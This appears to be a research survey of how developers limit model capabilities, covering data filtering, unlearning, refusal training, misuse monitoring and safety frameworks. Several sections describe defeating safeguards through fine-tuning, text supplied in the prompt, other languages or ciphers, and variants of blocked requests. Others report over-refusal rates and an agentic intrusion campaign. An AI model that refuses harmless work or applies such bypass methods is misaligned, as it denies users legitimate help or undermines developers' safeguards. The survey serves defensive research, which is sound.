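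Hernandez's 2025 MIT thesis, *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness*, bases the case for passive scoping on the principle of least privilege. In information security, this means giving a program or user only the access it needs, which also protects against unknown threats. Hernandez tested filters made from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at once. The filters made models safer than LoRA fine-tuning or prompting did, but left room for improvement.

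*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) applies the same principle to individual requests. Its method limits how much of a model's internal computation a request can reach, so one model can serve users with different levels of access. The method suppressed chosen abilities with limited damage to others. The restriction is reversible, which suits a company that runs its own model, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model could presumably lift the restriction.

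### Keeping a model to chosen tasks

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested whether models can learn to stay within a list of permitted tasks. In one experiment, they allowed Mistral 7B to do language tasks, such as summarising articles, and trained it to reject maths and programming. In another, they reversed the two groups. They then tested the models on kinds of request that appeared in neither group, including general requests such as writing a recipe. The table shows how often each model rejected requests outside its permitted tasks:

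| Method | Language tasks allowed: familiar rejections | Language tasks allowed: new kinds | Maths and programming allowed: familiar rejections | Maths and programming allowed: new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | 70% | 42% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 100% | 54% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 100% | 96% |
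| Classifier reading hidden states | 100% | 91% | 100% | 93% |

Fine-tuning taught the model to reject the kinds of request it had seen in training, but it rejected other requests outside the allowed list much less reliably. When language tasks were allowed, the fine-tuned model rejected fewer new kinds of request than a model given only instructions. This is a serious problem for passive scoping by example, because the developer names what to keep, but the training data must also show what to reject, and the model may learn to reject only the kinds shown.

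In a separate experiment, fine-tuning worked much better when the rejected examples came from more kinds of task. Circuit breakers did relatively well with little variety in the examples, but small changes in the number of training steps could greatly alter their results. The classifier did best overall on new kinds of request, but it also rejected 19% of the permitted language tasks. Circuit breakers and the system prompt alone each rejected 10%.

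These models still have the abilities they decline to use, so the experiments study a broader form of refusal. Such refusal can protect a narrow product against unfamiliar requests. The pharmacy's chatbot could turn away a Faroese request for help with stalking because the request has nothing to do with medicines or opening hours, even if the chatbot didn't recognise any harm. A general assistant gets much less protection, because almost every ordinary subject is on its list of allowed topics.

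### Filtering dangerous biology from the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to leave it out of the pretraining text. Current filters are often broad. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information and material unsuitable for work, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future versions.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that removes text related to biological threats from training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

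To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main pretraining data, stayed in without further checks. A small classifier then checked whether the rest were actually about dangerous biology, so that public-health advice that mentioned pathogens, for example, could stay in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

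The strong filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This cut 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final stage. The weak filter treated the main data the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of that stage's data.

Neither filter caused any apparent overall loss of ability outside biology. Filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats that came without a list of options. On multiple-choice versions, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. Circuit breakers lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, so a developer who looked only at those scores might have preferred circuit breakers.

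O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats to see how easily the knowledge would return. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. A company that adapts a filtered model for a harmless purpose is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident.

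This resistance is limited, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' training text, and anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than the extra training. The relatively harmless dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. They studied one subject and one size of model, relied on multiple-choice questions, and did not train the models to follow instructions.

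### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

Filtering removes what a model would otherwise remember, but a user or a search tool can put the same information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of scientific papers. The questions were hard for non-experts without the abstracts, but the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

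Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models largely prevented this, even though the answer was in the prompt. The two methods complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breakers interfere with the use of information from outside. None of the combinations worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

The test probably overstates how well supplied text can replace missing knowledge. Finding an answer in an abstract mainly requires reading, but planning a laboratory procedure would require background knowledge that no single abstract contains. A user who already has the right papers also gains less from the model. But an agent that can search the web may find the papers itself, so a developer who filters the training data has to consider which sources the model can reach.

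### Why unlearning is easier to reverse

Unlearning is meant to remove unwanted knowledge from a model that already has it. It costs much less than training a new model, and a developer can use it after discovering a problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares unlearning with filtering the training data, using models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The goal was to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping knowledge of biology.

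Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a useful document may contain only a few unwanted sentences. In one version of token filtering, they kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train it to predict them, and in the other they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder. When token and document filtering reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

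To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

slowdown = C / C₀

Here C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with placeholders. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging, though these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

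For unlearning, Rathi and Radford used a method called RMU, which pushes the model's hidden states for unwanted text towards a random direction while preserving those for other text. They then fine-tuned each of the largest models on medical text until it matched the unfiltered model:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
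| Token filtering, model can read the tokens | 3 |
| Token filtering with placeholders | 13 |

Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. Its error fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, probably because fine-tuning mostly had to uncover knowledge the model still contained, while the filtered models had to learn it. A low score immediately after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the ability is gone.

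Document filtering had a much smaller advantage here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, and measured recovery differently. The strictness of the filters may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much text to removing too little, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced missed medical text against wrongly removed text. Medicine is also a broader subject than biological threats, and related facts probably remain in many documents.

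Filtering can leave a model that answers badly instead of declining to answer. One of the filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The placeholder model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only had to distinguish familiar text from text it had never learned to predict. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

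Developers can therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, but only to refuse questions about a whole subject. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, which would make it hard to allow questions about one and refuse those about the other.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot used data removal on a leading open-weight model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it scaled up post-training. The model picked up this ability, which nobody had set out to teach it, from security material in the broader training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model and kept the general programming tasks.

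The company also measured a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

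Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points over K3. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about 17%. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0% of the tasks. The removal also put the released model below DeepSeek's instead of above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. But the released model still solves 81% of the tasks, so it remains highly capable of hacking.

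General skill probably explains much of what remained. Exploiting a flaw requires a model to understand code, test ideas and correct mistakes, which it also practises in ordinary programming. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, similarly argues that a system trained to reason like a chemist with a doctorate will understand explosives. If a model can work out an answer from general principles, removing documents that contain the answer will not be enough to remove the ability.

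The test also gave the model some of what it might have lacked. The agent received the program's source code and a short hint, and it had three attempts. Similarly, in the open-book biology test, filtered models could use information from the prompt.

Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't test the complete absence of security training either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so it could build on whatever K3 had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. Their results and Moonshot's are compatible if filtering works well against specific facts but less well against skills that a model can build from other skills. Training a programming model from scratch without security material would help separate the effect of general skill from that of K3's earlier knowledge.

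Reducing an ability matters more when refusals do little to limit its use. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes found that K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models but helped with it without refusing. Its safety gap for hacking would have been small, because it had few refusals to remove. If K3.1 Pro refuses as rarely, its safety depends mainly on the limits of its abilities.

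### Limits of removal

A developer can filter out a subject only after identifying it as dangerous, so data filtering is usually a form of active scoping. Passive scoping through data would require the developer to choose every subject to include, which is practical for a specialised product but much harder for a general assistant.

A filter that uses a list of English terms will also miss a Russian paper on the same subject, and a model that learns from that paper may be able to explain it in English. To remove a body of knowledge, a developer needs filters that recognise it in every language the model might learn it from. The toxicity filters for Apertus covered only nine languages.

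A model can also learn from the small amount of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short quotations in English documents. In their own experiments, even a small increase in labelling errors made an accurate filter much less effective. In larger models, removing more text compensated for these errors but somewhat weakened performance in other subjects. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter misses.

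Some dangerous knowledge is also valuable. Vaccine researchers need to understand pathogens, and security teams need to find flaws before attackers do. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of closed models could offer a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. The developer could make the full version by training the missing material back into the filtered model instead of starting again, though this would still be expensive for an outsider.

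Filtering has worked less well against harmful tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that a model's willingness to insult people or comply with a harmful request does not depend on precise facts, so removing a small set of documents cannot eliminate it.

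For languages and encodings, removal would usually do more harm than good. A model without Faroese could still give the same dangerous advice in English. Decoding is even harder to separate from other abilities. A developer could remove every example of ROT13 from the training data, but a model that can follow written instructions could still decode it by replacing letters using a key in the prompt. Removing that ability too would make the model worse at following instructions in general.

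## Preparing before release compared with repair after discovery

A developer that cannot remove an ability without damaging the model must still decide when to deal with the risk. It can train and filter before release against abilities the model might have, or it can release the model, watch how people use it and fix failures as they appear. Most developers do some of both, so in practice they must decide how much preparation is worthwhile.

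### Why a developer might wait

Most abilities that someone could guess at will never cause harm, but a developer that prepares for them before release still has to do the work. A team could list hundreds of rare languages, file formats and notations that a model might read. The model will be unable to read many of them, and it will read others too poorly to give useful help, as probably happened with many of Llama's answers in Yoruba. It will read some well, but nobody will use those to do harm.

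Waiting also gives the developer better information, because a real failure is easier to work from than a guess. If the model is hosted, meaning it runs only on computers the developer controls, every user gets a repair at once.

The repair is often a change to a filter. An input filter is a separate program, usually a smaller language model, that reads each request before the main model answers. An output filter reads the answer before the user sees it. A developer can retrain either filter without changing the main model's weights, which avoids the damage to refusals that later training can cause. Siddiqui and colleagues call these filters a standard part of commercial systems, but note that filters are also statistical models and make mistakes.

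The strongest reason to wait is that preparing for everything means refusing a lot of harmless requests.

### What over-refusal costs

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 requests from public tests to six commercial models in August 2026. For each refusal, Jordan recorded whether the model had written it or the provider's filter had stopped the request. The table shows the results for four of the models on three sets of harmless requests and one set of harmful ones:

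| Test | Opus 5, refused by the model | Opus 5, blocked by the filter | Haiku 4.5, refused by the model | GPT-5.6 sol, refused by the model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmless) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 6.2% | 17.4% | 32.8% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject (harmless) | 15.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 59.7% | 34.6% | 98.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |

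XSTest is the oldest of these sets, and all six models now do well on it. The newer sets contain harmless requests that look more alarming, and the models still refuse many of them. On every set except XSTest, Haiku 4.5 refused the most requests, both harmful and harmless, which suggests it is more cautious in general and not better at telling the two apart.

On OR-Bench-Hard, the filter accounted for 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals, so a developer who tested the model without it would have missed most of the over-refusal that users encounter. The filter also helped stop harmful requests, raising the share of HarmBench requests that went unanswered from 59.7% to 94.3%. These figures probably overstate what the filter adds, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Some refusals on the "harmless" sets may also be justified, as Neuwinger and colleagues found for OR-Bench.

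Over-refusal is much more common in the subjects that worry developers most. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 47 tasks in protein design, each in three versions. The versions asked for the same kind of work on different targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. They measured how well each model distinguished the first version from the last:

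J = share of highest-risk requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every highest-risk request and no harmless ones scores 1. A model that refuses both equally often scores 0. These are some of the results from May 2026:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Highest-risk requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
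| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Opus 4.7 refused harmless requests more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, while both refused all of the highest-risk ones. This test therefore showed no benefit from the extra caution, although it may have helped against disguised requests, which the test did not include.

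J also counts every refusal of a highest-risk request as correct, which is debatable because someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be developing a treatment. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few of these requests but 96% of a separate set of plainly harmful ones, so its low J may reflect a different standard for what counts as legitimate research. The results describe each company's whole service, including filters, and several of these companies have since released newer models.

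Refusing hacking requests involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

### Repair from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can repair a system after seeing one failure. They took six types of request that had drawn harmful answers from language models and gave each repair method as little as one example of each type. A language model then wrote about 1,000 similar requests per type, about other harms. In the best method, the researchers retrained an input filter on these requests and ordinary harmless ones.

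Averaged over three models, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new requests of the same types and by 93.6% for variants that differed from anything in the examples. The retrained filter refused ordinary requests only slightly more often than before.

Both reductions are large, but someone who tried variants would still get through 16 times as often as someone who repeated the original request. If a type of request succeeded half the time before the repair, it would succeed 0.2% of the time afterward, and its variants would succeed 3.2% of the time.

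Another method had a language model write text patterns to block the failures. It also worked well on the original types but lost much more of its effect on variants. The retrained filter improved greatly when developers wrote more practice requests, which are easy to produce.

The experiment somewhat favours repair. It assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the fact, and the researchers prepared the variants themselves, whereas real users can study a new filter and adapt to it. The models date from 2024.

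Other kinds of repair seem to transfer less well. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), filters that compare new requests with stored failures generalise weakly to variants, and updated rules miss forms that no rule matches. Some systems retrain only when a request looks unusual, so a harmful request that resembles ordinary traffic may never prompt a repair. *Rapid Poison* (2026) adds that developers may be unable to combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to corrupted training data.

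*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a simple way to see why coverage of variants matters so much. Imagine a system with N failures, where each search lands on one of the N at random, including those already repaired. If k failures remain, a search finds one of them with probability k/N, so the next discovery takes N/k searches on average. If each repair covers only the failure that prompted it, the expected number of searches needed to repair everything is:

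N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For 1,000 failures, the expected number of searches is about 7,500, and the last 20 failures take nearly half of them. If the same failures fall into 20 families of equal size and each repair covers a whole family, the expected number drops to about 72. A developer would therefore gain far more by making each repair cover a family than by making each narrow repair twice as fast.

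Repairing a failure in one language may well help prevent failures in others. Multilingual safety training reduced harmful answers in languages it had left out, so a developer who repaired the model after a failure in Faroese could include many other languages with little extra work. Code words are less promising, because learning what one means doesn't help in working out the next.

### When the failure comes to light too late

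A developer who waits to repair failures must first notice them, and may do so only after someone has exploited them. In late 2025, Anthropic reported disrupting an espionage campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers had used its coding tool to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organisations. The model had carried out most of the operation on its own. Shutting down the attackers' accounts could limit further damage but not undo what they had already done.

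Better monitoring shortens the delay. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

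On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger but more expensive classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Wei and colleagues called in 2023 for safeguards as capable as the models they protect. Self-assessment, in which a model is asked whether a request was harmful, meets this standard because the model is its own monitor. It may help even after a model has failed to refuse, because the models that Yong and Bach studied could still identify harm in requests that they answered.

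The 1% false-positive rate still creates a lot of review work at scale. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones. At the reported rates, the monitor would flag about 78 of those and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would depend on the urgency scores. The 78% also excludes any misuse that the stronger classifier did not recognise, and both the monitor and the classifier are most likely to miss unfamiliar kinds of harm.

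The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but the old copies keep working, and the developer usually cannot see how people use them. A user who runs a copy can leave out the filters or train the model further to weaken its refusals. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore regard control of the training data as the most robust protection for open-weight models. This control has to happen before release, as do latent adversarial training and every other safeguard built into the weights.

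### A rule for deciding

A rough calculation puts these considerations together. Preparing for an ability before release pays when:

p × g × h × T > C

Here p is the chance that the ability surfaces, and g is the share of the resulting harm that preparation would prevent. The harm per day is h, T is the number of days until repair, and C is the cost of preparing, in the same units as the harm. The left side is the harm the developer can expect to prevent.

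This example uses the illustrative values p = 0.3, g = 0.6, h = 1 and C = 20. If the developer repairs a hosted model in ten days, the left side is 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 × 10 = 1.8, far below C. If an open-weight model stays in use for 1,000 days, the left side is 180, and preparing is clearly worthwhile. The two sides are equal at about 111 days.

| Situation | Harm per day | Effective days | Expected harm prevented | Worth a cost of 20? |
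|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, complete repair after 10 days | 1 | 10 | 1.8 | No |
| Hosted model, repair stops 93.6% of the harm for the rest of the year | 1 | 33 | 5.9 | No |
| Hosted model, much more dangerous ability | 20 | 10 | 36 | Yes |
| Open-weight model in use for 1,000 days | 1 | 1,000 | 180 | Yes |

The second row uses Peng and colleagues' result for variants. Ten days of full exposure, plus 355 days at 6.4% of the original rate, cause as much harm as about 33 days without any repair. An incomplete repair can triple the exposure compared with a complete one. T must also include the time before anyone notices the failure, which may be much longer than the time needed to fix it.

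Dangerous biology belongs in the third row. The harm per day, h, is an average, so it can be high even if a disaster is unlikely on any given day. For example, a one in 10,000 daily chance of an event with a harm of 200,000 gives h = 20. Developers may set h too low because they lose customers through over-refusal, while most of the harm from misuse falls on other people.

One form of preparation can cover many abilities at once, in which case the developer should add up the expected harm prevented across all of them. For example, a general improvement in refusal might help with 100 possible abilities, each with a 5% chance of surfacing. If repair takes ten days and the other inputs are unchanged, the expected harm prevented is 100 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 1 × 10 = 30. This exceeds the cost of 20, although preparing for each ability separately at that cost would be a waste. If the general improvement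 prevented only 30% of the harm instead of 60%, the total would be 15, and waiting would be better.

Developers can estimate some of these inputs. Tests such as Jordan's indicate the over-refusal in C, and earlier failures give a rough T for a hosted model. For languages, MSafeTemp gives an estimate of g, because harmful answers in the languages left out of training fell by about 80% to 90%.

The chance p is the hardest to estimate, because nobody knows how many undiscovered abilities a model has. The harm h is almost as hard, because successful misuse often stays hidden and there is no record of the worst outcomes from which to calculate a rate. For an unforeseen harm, g is also a guess. The rule is therefore more useful for comparing a hosted model with an open-weight one, where T may differ a hundredfold, than for producing a single reliable number.

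### How safety frameworks allow for later discoveries

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks. These set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and which safeguards it will apply when a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

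The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall comes from companies not making commitments that others already make.

The frameworks were especially weak on abilities and risks that nobody has identified. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for commitments to look for unknown risks before release, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as biological weapons and hacking, although OpenAI promised in an earlier version of its framework to make a dedicated effort to find new categories.

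Monitoring for new risks after release was only slightly better. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having a process to identify them, while nine companies scored 10% or less. Meta also committed to designing new tests for any new threat it found, but only when a model could carry out the threat from start to finish.

Several companies promise to repeat their tests. Anthropic received full marks for specifying both a time interval and an increase in computation that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean company, tests every three months or when performance increases sixfold. Microsoft tests at least every six months, partly to find out what fine-tuning and new tools have added. Seven companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

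Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Their employer, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. One limitation it lists for its analysis is the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

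These frameworks are beginning to gain legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. The code, published in July 2025, also requires monitoring after release and a safety margin for improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment. California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because a vague framework is hard to violate, such penalties could discourage developers from making specific promises.

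A safety margin means acting before a test result reaches the level considered dangerous. If a score of 80% would be dangerous, a company might switch on its safeguards at 60%. The margin has to be larger than any gain that better elicitation could produce after the test. That gain can be large, as the AI Security Institute found in tests with larger token budgets.

Companies have also switched on safeguards before confirming that a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold requiring those protections. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

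### A broad filter, later narrowed

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows the drawbacks of such caution and how a company can reduce them. Anthropic's tests had already shown that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and the company did not yet have a filter that could reliably separate dangerous requests from legitimate research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter flagged a request, a less capable Claude model answered instead.

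This made Fable 5 much less useful for some purposes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active. The filters had less effect on Agents' Last Exam, a broader test of agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 22.0% when tasks sent to the weaker model were included.

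Anthropic considered holding the whole model back until the filter improved, which would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, defends the decision not to wait on the similar ground that users would otherwise have got the weaker model all the time instead of about 5% of the time. It still urges Anthropic to reduce that 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

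On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the filter after rewriting the rules that define dangerous and harmless content, consulting experts and retraining the filter on new examples. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Fable 5 still does not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students did.

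The developer of a hosted model can lower C after release, although the decision rule usually treats it as fixed. Anthropic could accept a very broad filter because it had to keep the filter for only a few weeks. A company that builds the same caution into an open-weight model cannot remove it from existing copies, though users may remove it themselves.

Developers can also widen the margin again when a model becomes more capable. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1's hacking filters because the model had become better at hacking. The filters still caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but they triggered more often than Opus 5's.

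### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating limits on what a model can do as a by-product of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Alignment depends on context. A detailed answer about poisons may be appropriate for a toxicologist but not for someone planning a murder, and users can exploit this by inventing a harmless purpose. Capability control, as they define it, sets limits that hold in every context, such as a ban on practical guidance for making a human pathogen more lethal, regardless of who asks or why.

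They describe three places to impose such limits: the training data, the model's weights and the system around the model. Each has its own weaknesses, so they want developers to combine all three.

If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes were independent, only one dangerous request in 1,000 would get past all three. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent when requests take unfamiliar forms. For example, a data filter, trained refusals and an output filter that were all based on English examples could all fail on a request in Faroese. Combining safeguards helps most when they depend on different information.

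Some limits on the system around a model do not depend on recognising harm. In information-flow control, the developer labels each piece of information according to how far the system should trust it or who may see it. The system then tracks these labels and blocks certain actions, such as a bank transfer that an untrusted web page has influenced. This can give a firm guarantee even if the model has abilities that nobody has discovered. Similarly, an agent without access to a people-search service cannot use one to find a former partner, however skilled it is. Information-flow control needs labels that the developer can trust, and tracing the influence of every piece of information can take more computation than producing the answer.

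The opposing view is that a well-aligned model needs no separate limits, because its general good judgement would keep it from misusing any ability it had. Siddiqui and colleagues call this position "alignment sufficiency". It is appealing for abilities nobody has elicited, because developers would not need to list them in advance. A model that understood why stalking is wrong would refuse to help with it in Faroese, in a cipher or through a tool that did not exist during its training. This view has some support from OpenAI's finding that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour on seemingly unrelated safety tests.

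Siddiqui and colleagues reply that judgement which responds to context will also respond to false context, so the most dangerous abilities need a hard backstop. They also suspect that most of the performance loss people blame on alignment comes from limits on capabilities. If so, spreading those limits over data, weights and filters might reduce performance less than relying on post-training alone. They report no experiment that separates the effect of capability limits from that of alignment.

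A second objection is that removal is futile because knowledge in a large model is too interconnected to take out one dangerous part without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that complete removal is difficult and that a model may rebuild missing knowledge from harmless facts. They argue that making misuse harder is still worthwhile, since most people who would misuse a model have limited time and money. Leaving out security material weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability but left most of it in place, which fits both sides of this argument.

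The case for a hard limit on content is strongest for a few catastrophic harms that a developer can name in advance and that few people have a legitimate need to pursue. Even then, the limit will hinder some vaccine researchers, who may need separate access. The case is much weaker for stalking, because a rule that ignores context cannot distinguish a stalker's use of ordinary facts from harmless uses. A hard limit also has to state what it forbids, so it cannot cover a harm that nobody has thought of. For such harms, the developer has to rely on the model's judgement, on monitoring and on restricting what the model can access.
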